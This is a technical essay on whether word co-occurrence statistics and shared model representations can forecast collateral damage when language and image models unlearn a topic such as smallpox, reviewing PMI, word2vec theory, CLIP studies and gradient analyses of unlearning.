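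Association scores computed from a corpus reproduce some of the human word-association norms. In a set of norms that Church and Hanks cite, the most common responses to "doctor" were "nurse", "sick", "health", "medicine", "hospital", "man", "sickness" and "lawyer". Their score gave "dentists", "nurses", "treating", "treat" and "hospitals". Two of these five match the norms and the rest are reasonable, but this is only one example, and the corpus was newswire. In their 2004 article on the South Florida norms, Nelson and colleagues mentioned co-occurrence as an alternative measure of the strength between two words and left open which measure was best.

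A measure may also suit one purpose and not another. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) found that PMI was poor at detecting statistically significant co-occurrence, but noted that this did not make it a poor measure of word association. Predicting unlearning damage is a third purpose, so a measure's success at predicting human responses is weak evidence that it will predict this damage.

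A developer can look up word association norms without access to the training corpus. But the norms consist mostly of everyday words and probably omit much of the vocabulary in a forget set of virology papers. They also combine co-occurrence with similarity. People answer "book" with "read", a word that often appears with it, but Nelson and colleagues report that they answer "dinner" with "supper" and "lunch", which are similar things.

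### Horse, jockey and donkey

First-order association links words that appear together, such as "horse" and "jockey". Second-order similarity links words that appear in the same contexts, such as "horse" and "donkey". All the scores above measure first-order association. To get second-order similarity, a researcher lists each word's scores with many context words and compares the lists. Suppose the positive PMI values are these:

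| | hooves | hay | saddle | race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| donkey | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| jockey | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A common way to compare two rows u and v is the cosine, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have no context in common:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ² )

The cosine similarity is 0.87 for "horse" and "donkey" and 0.67 for "horse" and "jockey". Suppose that, in a million documents, "horse" occurs in 5,000, "donkey" in 300 and "jockey" in 100, and that "horse" shares 45 documents with "donkey" and 80 with "jockey". PMI is 4.9 bits for "horse" and "donkey" and 7.3 bits for "horse" and "jockey". "Jockey" is therefore closer to "horse" by first-order association, which PMI measures, while "donkey" is closer by second-order similarity, which the cosine measures.

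Embedding distance mostly measures second-order association, meaning how similar the contexts of two words are. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) notes that word vectors such as those of word2vec are roughly compressed tables of PMI, so words with similar PMI profiles tend to have similar vectors. When a model unlearns smallpox, embedding distance would therefore flag the insect poxvirus, which appears in similar contexts, while co-occurrence would flag the milkmaids, who are mentioned alongside smallpox.

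If a developer removes "horse", the two measures predict different losses. If the developer deleted every document that mentions horses and retrained the model, the training data would lose 80 percent of its documents on jockeys but only 15 percent of those on donkeys. First-order association predicts this difference well, and the retrained model should be worse at questions about jockeys.

Editing the existing model might instead damage knowledge of donkeys more than knowledge of jockeys. Suppose the procedure makes "hay" less likely after "the horse ate". If the model uses much the same internal structure for "the donkey ate", "hay" will become less likely there too. Second-order similarity would predict this damage. But the forget set also contains sentences about jockeys, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in them, so first-order association could predict some of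 the damage too. Researchers have tried a horse-and-donkey erasure in image models, where visual similarity could also cause damage.

Test questions are fairer when their answers don't mention the target. "What does a jockey ride?" is a bad question because the answer is "a horse", which the developer wanted the model to forget. "What are a jockey's silks?" and "What do donkeys eat?" are better.

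Pairs that score high on only one of the two measures are also hard to find. Nava and Wyart used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and found that words closer together in it appear together more often. "Tree", for example, appears with "plant" more than with "organism". In their sample of words for living things, the fitted curve for a statistic similar to PMI fell by about 71 percent with each step of distance. Things of the same kind therefore tend to be associated in both ways. If a study picks topics at random and finds that co-occurrence predicts damage, second-order similarity may be the real cause. A better test would deliberately include jockeys and donkeys, along with ponies, which score high on both measures, and yeast, which scores low on both.

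### Hard cases

Counts based on spelling combine the different senses of a word. Church and Hanks quote a list in which "bank" appears with "money" and "loan" but also with "river" and "swim". Evert's list for "rose" includes "shrub" and "petal" alongside "gun" and "axl", which come from the band Guns N' Roses and its singer, Axl Rose. Such counts would predict that unlearning the singer harms knowledge of petals.

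Ambiguity also makes real associations look weaker. Suppose "bank" occurs in 5,000 of a million documents, but means the side of a river in only 500. If "heron" occurs in 100 documents, 20 of them about river banks, its PMI is 5.3 bits with the spelling "bank" and 8.6 bits with the river sense alone.

A language model can usually use the surrounding words to tell a word's senses apart, so damage to one sense need not reach the other. But an edit can also affect the word itself, regardless of sense, as in the *Challenger* example, and a count based on spelling might better predict that kind of failure. Nava and Wyart excluded candidate words with more than one sense, which is reasonable for a theory of meaning but avoids the difficulty.

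First-order association can miss synonyms that rarely appear together. British writers tend to use "aubergine" and American writers "eggplant", and few documents use both. If the words occur in 300 and 400 of a million documents, chance would put them together in 0.12 documents, so a count of zero is no surprise. Their positive PMI is then zero, the same as for two unrelated words, even though their contexts are nearly identical. Removing "eggplant" should harm knowledge of aubergines more than almost any other knowledge, and first-order association would not predict this. The harm would not be collateral damage if the developer wanted the model to forget the vegetable, because a model that still knew all about aubergines would have failed to unlearn it.

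**A part that always appears with its whole.** Suppose that "fetlock", a joint in a horse's leg, occurs in 20 documents, all of which mention horses. P(horse | fetlock) is 1, so deleting the documents on horses leaves no training data on fetlocks. Deleting the documents on fetlocks removes only 20 of the 5,000 on horses, or 0.4 percent. PMI is 7.6 bits in both directions, and it would still be 7.6 if "fetlock" occurred in 2,000 documents, all mentioning horses. Second-order similarity might place "fetlock" nearer to "ankle" than to "horse", and so underestimate the risk of losing it. But a model retrained without the documents on horses would also lack information about fetlocks, so by the retraining standard this loss is not collateral damage.

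## Does corpus co-occurrence shape what a model represents?

The argument's first premise is that things that often appear together in the training corpus come to share internal structure in the model. For simple word vectors, this follows almost directly from the mathematics. For language and image models, the evidence is mostly correlational and is more informative about large groups of words than about individual pairs such as smallpox and milkmaids.

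### What word2vec learns from a corpus

Word2vec is a program that learns a vector for each word by moving a small window through a corpus. Its best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives every word two vectors. The word vector, w, applies when the word is at the centre of the window, and the context vector, c, applies when it is a neighbour of the central word. To score a pair, the model takes the dot product w · c, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It then turns the score into a probability that the pair really occurred in the corpus:

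P(real) = σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

For every real pair, training creates k fake pairs by combining the central word with words drawn at random according to their frequency. Training then adjusts the vectors to give real pairs a high probability and fake pairs a low one.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims for. Let O be the number of times a pair occurs in the corpus and E the number expected by chance. The same pair turns up about kE times among the fakes, so the part of the training objective that depends on it is

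O · log σ(w · c) + kE · log σ(−w · c)

Setting the derivative with respect to w · c to zero gives e^(w · c) = O / (kE). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

w · c = log (O / E) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

Suppose the earlier figures for "smallpox" and "vaccine", O = 60 and E = 1, were window counts, and k is 5. The pair then appears in training 60 times as real and about 5 times as fake, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 60/65, or about 0.92. The dot product that produces this estimate is ln 12 (about 2.5), which equals the PMI in natural logarithms, ln 60 (about 4.1), minus ln 5 (about 1.6).

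Multiplying all the word vectors by all the context vectors therefore gives a table of PMI values, each lowered by log k. Writing a large table as the product of two smaller ones is called factorization. Word2vec does this implicitly, because it never builds the large table.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of about 190,000 words, which form 36 billion pairs, and vectors with a few hundred entries can't satisfy the equation for all of them. Training penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones. With 1,000 entries per vector, the trained models were 6 to 7.4 percent off the best possible value of the objective.

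The dot product between one word's word vector and the other's context vector thus stores their first-order association. Second-order similarity appears as similarity between two word vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context, their word vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector, so they must be identical as long as the context vectors point in enough different directions. "Horse" and "donkey" have similar PMI with "hooves" and "hay", so training gives them similar vectors even if the two words never appear in the same window. Levy and Goldberg describe this as an intuition and knew of no formal proof for the vectors that word2vec learns, which only approximate the equation.

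Most people who use word2vec keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. The distances they measure therefore mostly reflect second-order similarity, even though the training data contained only first-order pairs.

A language model also scores each token by taking the dot product of an activation, computed from the text so far, and a stored vector for that token, called its unembedding. But the activation depends on all the preceding text, so no equation as simple as Levy and Goldberg's describes what the model learns. Researchers have instead looked for the same geometry in word vectors and in language models.

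### Months in a circle

Words for the months form a circle inside language models, with December next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to co-occurrence. They counted how often words fell within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, kept the 25,000 most common words, and computed a score close to PMI for every pair. The score for two months depended mainly on the time between them, so April and June scored about the same as October and December.

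They proved that, when this pattern holds, the main dimensions of the word vectors are waves over the year. If the score falls exponentially as months get further apart, the strength of the wave that repeats n times a year is proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is larger when the score falls more slowly. The once-a-year wave is therefore the strongest. It comes as a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The researchers found both shapes in word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

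They then tested whether the circle would survive without the counts that seem to produce it. For every pair of months, they replaced the co-occurrence probability with the value expected by chance, which changed 144 of the table's 625 million cells. Word vectors with 1,000 entries, computed from the altered table, still put the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May" because its other meaning distorts its vector. The dot products between the new month vectors were also close to the original scores.

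The circle remained because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. When Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without the month-month scores, they recovered the order of the months. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

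Their explanation is that each seasonal word i has a time of year tᵢ when it is most common. Averaging over the year, the PMI of two such words depends only on the gap between their times:

PMI(i, j) = log (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K is large for small gaps. Every additional seasonal word strengthens this pattern in the table, while the number of erased cells stays at 144. With enough seasonal words, erasing those cells barely changes the main dimensions. The effect depends on compression: in the idealised theory, vectors with one entry for every word in the vocabulary would reproduce the altered table, gap included.

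Karkada and colleagues also cite an earlier study of word vectors that deleted sentences from the corpus itself. Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" still worked after every sentence containing both "king" and "queen" was removed. No one has retrained Gemma without the relevant sentences, so this part of the evidence applies only to word vectors.

These results make the PMI of a single pair less useful for forecasting damage than it looks. "Smallpox" and some harmless disease may seldom appear together but still share structure because hundreds of words, such as "outbreak", "fever" and "dose", connect them. "Smallpox" and "milkmaids" have a high PMI, but compression may lose much of that link if only a handful of words, such as "Jenner" and "cowpox", support it.

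One remedy would be to compress the PMI table first and base the forecast on the reconstructed scores. These scores are computed from word vectors, so the forecast would become a form of embedding similarity. It might predict overlap better than raw PMI, but it would be less likely to add information beyond the embedding distance the developer can already measure.

### From plants and animals to birds and fish

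Taxonomies give similar evidence. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. From this they derived that the leading dimensions of word vectors should separate broad branches, and later dimensions should separate finer ones. In their example, one of the leading dimensions separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

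They tested this on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they compared the predicted leading dimensions with those of word2vec-style vectors and of Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Both matched the prediction much better than they did with the words shuffled.

The same theory reproduced a pattern that other researchers had explained by its usefulness to the model. In Gemma, the direction that turns "animal" into "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal", so the model could change the kind of animal it represents while still representing an animal. Vectors built only from average co-occurrence have nearly the same property. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to the model without having arisen for that purpose.

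However, the theory uses a curve fitted to average co-occurrence, so it predicts the same similarity for every pair of words at the same distance in the tree. Its match with Gemma shows that the model's geometry follows the taxonomy, as average co-occurrence does. But forecasting unlearning damage from co-occurrence requires that two words with an unusually high PMI for their distance share more structure than other pairs, which the match can't show.

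### Facts and the words that state them

Much of what a developer wants to preserve consists of facts, which link a subject to an object. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents facts more simply when their subjects and objects often appear together. They called a relation, such as a country's capital, linear if the same matrix and offset could turn any country's activation into the activation that produces its capital.

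They estimated the matrix for each relation from eight examples and then used it to change the model's answers. For example, if the model correctly completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", an edit to the activation for "Miles Davis" should make it answer "guitar" instead. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that produce the intended answer.

The study covered 24 relations in three models with public training data: GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two sizes of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo, Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone.

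Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together in the training data at least about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Relations that reached these counts early in OLMo's training already had high causality then.

A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. The stars and constellations in the study appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but the relation's causality score was 44 percent.

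This is the most direct evidence that first-order co-occurrence matters in full-sized language models, but its support for the premise is limited. The counts are raw, so they mix association with frequency, although the lower correlations for subjects and objects alone suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. The counts are also averages over each relation. When Merullo and colleagues estimated counts for individual items from OLMo's representations, their estimates for objects were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time. For subject-object pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing the average, though they note that the pair counts were tightly clustered, which makes the average hard to beat.

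A high causality score means that the same matrix links France to Paris and Spain to Madrid, not that the subject and object have similar representations. If unlearning the capital of France damaged that matrix, the model might lose the capital of Spain as well. The number of documents that mention both Paris and Madrid would predict this risk poorly, because the two facts share a relation even if no one writes about them together.

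### Objects in familiar company

CLIP, a family of models that links images and text, allows a different test. Each model has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text, and training brings each image's vector close to its caption's. To identify the object in a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a broom" and chooses the closest phrase.

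Qu and Xie tested whether CLIP recognises objects better when they appear alongside things they often occur with. They computed the PMI of each pair of the LAION-400M caption words described earlier, after adding 1 to the pair counts and 10,000 to the single-word counts, which gave a finite score even to pairs that never appeared together. They chose 200,000 pairs, each combining a class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with another visible thing. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made a picture from the caption.

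A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the ImageNet object more often when the object and the concept paired with it had high pointwise mutual information (PMI). The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 percent of pairs than for the bottom 5 percent. This correlation must describe average accuracy over groups of images, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image and a 14-point gap is too small to produce such a high correlation image by image. PMI therefore predicts the trend across groups very well but explains little of the variation between individual images.

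The image generator may also draw strange combinations badly, which would make them harder to recognise regardless of what CLIP had learned. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs of the same kind, but made little difference on the generated images. Larger CLIP models helped only slightly. On the generated images, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

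LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image network to a language model, had a similar weakness. On questions about text in images, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with PMI, and the gap was 15 points. Qu and Xie also tested a version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. PMI from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy about equally well, with a correlation of 0.76. A developer who can't see a model's training corpus may therefore be able to count co-occurrences in a similar public one. Association norms would be even easier to use, but these studies all used corpus counts, so they don't show whether norms would work.

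The CLIP results concern accuracy and do not show how the model represents objects internally. They plausibly mean that CLIP identifies an object partly from what usually appears with it, so that a jockey makes a horse easier to recognise. If so, CLIP's ability to recognise horses depends partly on its representation of jockeys, as the first premise would predict.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept those showing combinations of objects that never occurred in CLIP's training data, although each object occurred separately. CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, and it succeeded if the right one was among its top ten choices. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar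 ones. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were, which the researchers summarised with the geometric mean of their frequencies:

f(x) = (f(o₁) · f(o₂) · … · f(oₙ))^(1/n)

They infer that CLIP learns to represent objects independently, even though some objects appear together in the training data much more often than others.

The two studies may be compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a photograph of a dog, a bench and a kite as new if the three had never appeared together, even if every pair of them was common. Many of their new combinations could therefore have had ordinary PMI. Finding a photograph among the top ten is also an easier test than naming one object exactly. An object's frequency may largely determine how well CLIP recognizes it, with the objects that appear alongside it making a smaller difference. That would still be a problem for the co-occurrence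 forecast, since a model that represents objects mostly separately could forget one and retain those that usually appear with it.

### What the counts leave out

A model's representations can also change during training while the co-occurrence counts stay the same. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models on invented languages, repeating the same data thousands of times, so the counts were constant throughout. In the simplest language, each input combined an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a kind of shape such as "small circle", and the correct output was a single label such as "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, the models represented red circles as more similar to red squares than to blue squares. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, especially in larger models, and the distances between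 labels had become more equal.

Zhao and colleagues were surprised that the early pattern appeared, because inputs with different labels never shared a next word. But "dark red" appeared in examples of both red circles and red squares, so counting which words occur in the same example would have revealed the connection. The late stage is a bigger problem for forecasting. It may matter less for large language models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, though Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

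Some similarities between a model's representations come more from how it tokenizes text than from what its corpus contains. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that it had similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which share their last two digits. An edit aimed at knowledge of events in 1835 might therefore also affect knowledge of 1935, even if the two years rarely appear together in the corpus.

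Abilities are even harder to connect with counts. Suppose the developer who removes smallpox knowledge wants the model to keep helping scientists plan experiments. No word reliably marks this ability. "Experiment" appears in many news stories that involve no planning, while a laboratory protocol may never use the word. Merullo and colleagues restricted their study to factual relations partly because other associations are difficult to count. For example, language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Wiedemer and colleagues likewise counted only physical objects because their method could not reliably identify actions or styles.

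A developer could ask a classifier to label each training document with the abilities it demonstrates, such as planning, then count how often each ability appears with each topic. The counts would depend on what the classifier accepted as planning. They could also mislead when an ability is widespread. If documents on virology, chemistry and engineering all demonstrate planning at the average rate for the corpus, planning has zero PMI with each subject. The developer would then forecast that unlearning virology leaves planning unharmed, even if the model uses the same internal structure to plan experiments in all three fields.

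## Does damage spread through shared representations and gradients?

The argument's second premise is that damage spreads through shared representations. Mathematical analysis supports this for a single small update step and for simple models, and experiments on image classifiers mostly support it too. The relation is weaker in language models, where measures that ignore the forget set sometimes predict the damage just as well.

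### One step of gradient ascent

Let L_f be the model's loss on a forgotten example f, and g_f the gradient of that loss. One step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the parameters from θ to θ + ηg_f. For a retained example q, whose own gradient is g_q, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L_q(θ + ηg_f) ≈ L_q(θ) + η (g_q · g_f)

The loss on q therefore changes by about the step size η times the dot product of the two gradients, while the loss on f itself rises by about η|g_f|². If η is 0.001, both gradients have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.3, the step raises the loss on f by about 0.1 and the loss on q by about 0.03. If the gradients were perpendicular, the loss on q would stay about the same, and if they pointed in opposite directions, it would fall.

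For the last layer of a language model, this dot product splits into two factors. Let h be the activation that enters the layer, and let e be the error, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. Then, counting only the parameters of that layer,

g_q · g_f = (e_q · e_f) × (h_q · h_f)

The second factor is the overlap between the two representations. The first, e_q · e_f, depends on which token comes next in each text. "The horse ate" and "the donkey ate" have similar activations and the same next token, "hay", so damage spreads from one to the other. "The capital of France is" and "the capital of Spain is" may also have similar activations, but their answers differ. Making "Paris" less likely frees some probability for "Madrid", so the unlearning step may slightly improve the answer about Spain. For example, if a model has a three-word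 vocabulary and gives the correct word a probability of 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, e_q · e_f is 0.24 when both texts have the same correct word and −0.12 when they have different ones.

A shared representation is therefore not enough to cause damage, at least in this layer and for one step. The estimate also omits a second-order term that grows with the square of the step size, and both gradients change over the many steps of an unlearning run.

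### Why damage stays close to the forget set

Dolgova and Stich worked out what happens over many steps in linear regression, where each example is a list of features x and the model predicts x · θ. They start from a model trained on all the data, run T steps of gradient ascent on the squared error of one deleted point, and compare the result with a retrained model. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted point by 1 + 2η|x_f|². It also shifts the error on every retained point by 2η(x_q · x_f) times the current error on the deleted point. Averaged over the noise in the data, the extra squared error on a retained point is

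excess loss ≈ c · σ² · (x_q · x_f)²

c = [ ((1 + 2η|x_f|²)ᵀ − 1) / |x_f|² ]²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and T in the second line is an exponent. The approximation improves as the training set grows. Because c is the same for every retained point, the ranking of the damage depends only on the overlap with the deleted point. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives nine times the damage of a cosine of 0.3, since 0.81/0.09 = 9.

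With η at 0.05, c is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the damage by about 13 without changing which points are damaged most. A forecast based on overlap could therefore rank the topics correctly and still be far off about the amount of damage.

The damage depends on the square of the overlap, although the first-order estimate depends on the overlap itself. In linear regression, the dot product of the gradients is proportional to the product of the error on q, the error on f and x_q · x_f. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so first-order gains on some points almost cancel first-order losses on others. This leaves the second-order term, which is always a loss. The formula therefore describes average damage, and the model may improve on a particular neighbour of the deleted point.

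Dolgova and Stich also analysed random labelling, an unlearning method that trains the model on the forget set with the correct labels replaced by random ones. Here the model is a logistic regression with two classes and more features than examples. Its score for an example, the logit, is x · θ, and a logit of 0 means a probability of 50 percent. If the developer deletes one point and uses no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters), then

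change in logit of q = (x_q · x_f / |x_f|²) × change in logit of f

Suppose a retained point q and a forget point f both start with a logit of 4 (a probability of 98 percent), and training on random labels lowers f's logit to 1. If q has a cosine of 0.9 with f, its logit falls to 1.3 (79 percent). If the cosine is 0.3, it falls only to 3.1 (96 percent). When the forget set has many points, the damage to q depends on how much of x_q lies in the space they span.

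Running the method for longer does not bring the model closer to a retrained one. With some weight decay, every logit drifts towards 0 on average, so the model ends up giving roughly equal probability to the possible answers to every question.

### What training on the retain set repairs

Most unlearning methods also train on retained material, which should undo some of this damage. In Dolgova and Stich's logistic model, combining random labels with training on the entire retain set makes the unlearned model agree again with the retrained model on every retained training point, in the limit of long training and very weak weight decay. The two models can still disagree on a new point that mixes a retained part with a forgotten part, because training restores the logit of the retained part while random labels hold the logit of the forgotten part at 0. If the retrained model gives the two parts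 logits of 2 and 1.5, it gives the new point a logit of 3.5, and the unlearned model gives it 2.

A developer who trains the model on a retain set of vaccine articles and then tests it on the same articles could therefore find no damage, even though the model has become worse at answering new questions about vaccines. In practice, the retain set is only a sample of what the developer wants the model to keep, so it leaves out much of that knowledge.

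Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, found that training on retained data also changes which kind of overlap matters. They studied methods that minimise the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. In linear regression with n training examples, one of them forgotten, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on any point a is

gap = (ρ/n) · k_af · e_f / (1 − (ρ/n) · k_ff)

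where e_f is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example and k_af = x_aᵀH⁻¹x_f. This k is a dot product in which each direction counts less the more strongly the retained data constrain it. H, the curvature of the retain loss, measures that constraint.

Suppose two examples share a common feature, which adds 0.36 to their ordinary dot product, and a rare one, which adds 0.09. If the curvature is 10 along the common feature and 0.5 along the rare one, the features contribute 0.036 and 0.18 to k. The rare feature matters five times as much as the common one because little in the retain set stops the edit from changing it. PMI similarly discounts co-occurrences that happen only because both words are common. This is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to expect PMI to predict damage better than raw counts do.

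A more distinctive forgotten example has a larger k_ff, which shrinks the denominator and makes the edit disturb everything else more. As (ρ/n)k_ff rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the multiplier rises from 2 to 10. No measure of overlap between two topics can capture this effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the formula on small neural networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For three methods with a retain term, predicted and actual changes in the outputs on retained images had correlations of 0.72 to 0.97. When the network unlearned a whole digit through gradient ascent with retain training, the correlation was 0.95 with the curvature weighting and 0.59 without it.

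These runs were unusually favourable to the formula because they started at the retrained model and moved only a tiny distance from it. Real unlearning has to start from the original model. When runs on MNIST started there, the network settled on a different solution, and the formula's predictions for the forgotten images barely correlated with what happened. Predictions also failed for gradient ascent without a retain term, with correlations on retained images between −0.11 and 0.29.

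### Evidence from image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich tested their theory on MNIST by unlearning the digit 9. Over ten repeats, digits whose representations were closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining, whether the unlearning used gradient ascent or random labels. This trend is suggestive at best because it is based on only nine digits.

Their larger test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They deleted either 50 or 90 percent of the training images of couches and measured accuracy on the remaining couch images. The table compares this with accuracy on all retained images. Influence unlearning directly estimates how the parameters would differ if the model had been trained without the forget set.

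| Model | Half deleted: all retained images | Half deleted: retained couches | 90% deleted: all retained images | 90% deleted: retained couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 94.8% | 32.4% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 68.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 17.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 75.6% |

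When half the couch images are deleted, influence unlearning looks almost perfect on average but misclassifies a quarter of the couches it was supposed to keep. These retained couches are an extreme case because they share both a label and an appearance with the forgotten images. An edit that makes the output "couch" less likely will hurt them however the model represents them. The results across all images are better evidence for the premise, because accuracy and confidence fell further below the retrained model's as similarity to the forget set rose. This held for both retained and new images.

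Dolgova and Stich's own remedy is the local teacher, a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images nearest to the forget set. They use its predictions as labels for the forgotten images. These labels are close to what a retrained model would predict, so less error spreads to neighbouring images. The remedy's success supports their view that wrong labels cause much of the damage and that shared representations spread it to other examples.

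They also describe a way to find the vulnerable region with little compute. They took a single step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model and measured how far accuracy fell at each level of similarity. Accuracy fell most on the most similar images. A developer with access to the model could do the same before unlearning smallpox, so any forecast from co-occurrence counts would have to be judged against this trial step.

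In one experiment, however, unlearning did less damage to the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones than to retained images overall. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 5,000 of its 40,000 training images, chosen at random. Their baseline method resets the 30 percent of parameters that matter most to the forget set and retrains them on the retained images. For each forgotten image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class. Accuracy on these 4,575 neighbours was 0.31 percentage points below the retrained model's, compared with 0.49 points for the whole retain set.

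The neighbours thus lost slightly less than average. The gap of 0.31 points amounts to only about 14 images, but Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Neighbours tend to be typical images with many others like them, which makes them easy to relearn, whereas unusual images depend on memorisation. The result also fits Dolgova and Stich's theory, because the method's training after the reset included the neighbours, and such training repairs this kind of damage. When the researchers chose parameters that mattered to the forget set but not to the retain set, the neighbours' loss fell to as little as 0.04 points.

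### Evidence from language models

Several studies find that unlearning also does more damage near the forget set in language models. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, retained samples whose representations were closer to the forget set changed more after unlearning, and the proposed method trains more often on those samples. *GONE* (2026) compared the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones and found a 10 percent gap in the probability of the correct answer after unlearning. That comparison would be stronger if it used the change in probability, since the two groups of facts may have differed before the edit. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) repairs the samples most strongly correlated with the forget set in a second stage, after the forgetting. Other researchers have examined gradient correlations for personal data and proved a theorem about overlap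 in diffusion models.

A stricter test is whether overlap predicts damage to individual examples before the edit. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail ran this test on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. They computed an approximate version of their curvature-weighted overlap for 400 retained questions, then unlearned some of the invented authors. For each question, they measured the gap between the unlearned model's loss and the retrained reference model's loss. The rank correlation between overlap and this gap was between 0.26 and 0.49 across five combinations of method and forget set.

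Those correlations are well above chance, but two simpler scores, the original model's loss on the retained question and the length of that question's gradient, did about as well. In four of the five comparisons, the simpler score had the higher correlation. Neither simpler score uses the forget set, so some questions may be fragile enough that almost any edit will disturb them. TOFU may also be a poor place to see the effect of overlap, because its questions all concern invented authors and follow similar patterns, so they may differ little in how closely they relate to the forgotten ones.

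Ordinary fine-tuning gives stronger evidence for fragility. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models separately on each of 85 new tasks and recorded how much worse each model did on about 140,000 documents from its original training data. For OLMo 1B, they compared this forgetting with four measures of how each task related to each document.

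| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the words used | −0.049 |
| Similarity of the representations | 0.021 |
| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.061 |
| Dot product of the document's gradient with the total change in the parameters | −0.003 |

The last of these is the first-order estimate applied to a whole training run, and it did not predict the forgetting at all. Yet forgetting largely affected the same documents whatever the model was learning. Multiplying a fragility score for each document by a strength score for each task explained more than half of the variation, and using three such pairs of scores explained at least 69 percent.

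Fine-tuning on a new task differs from unlearning in two ways that could explain the low correlations. It lowers the loss on its training texts, whereas unlearning raises it, and the tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, did not target the subject of any particular document. Unlearning smallpox does target a subject, so relatedness is more likely to matter. Still, anyone who tests co-occurrence should first check how much of the damage is the same for every forget set. Su and colleagues' 10,000 pairs of forget sets and topics would suit this check well.

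Jin and Ren used the pattern to forecast forgetting. After fine-tuning on a new task, they measured forgetting on just 30 documents and inferred the rest from earlier tasks with similar effects. This was usually more accurate than a network trained to predict forgetting from the texts. An earlier study, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), had more success with learned representations, though its simplest forecasting method worked only when fine-tuning was confined to the model's last layer.

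### Changing the entanglement and keeping the data

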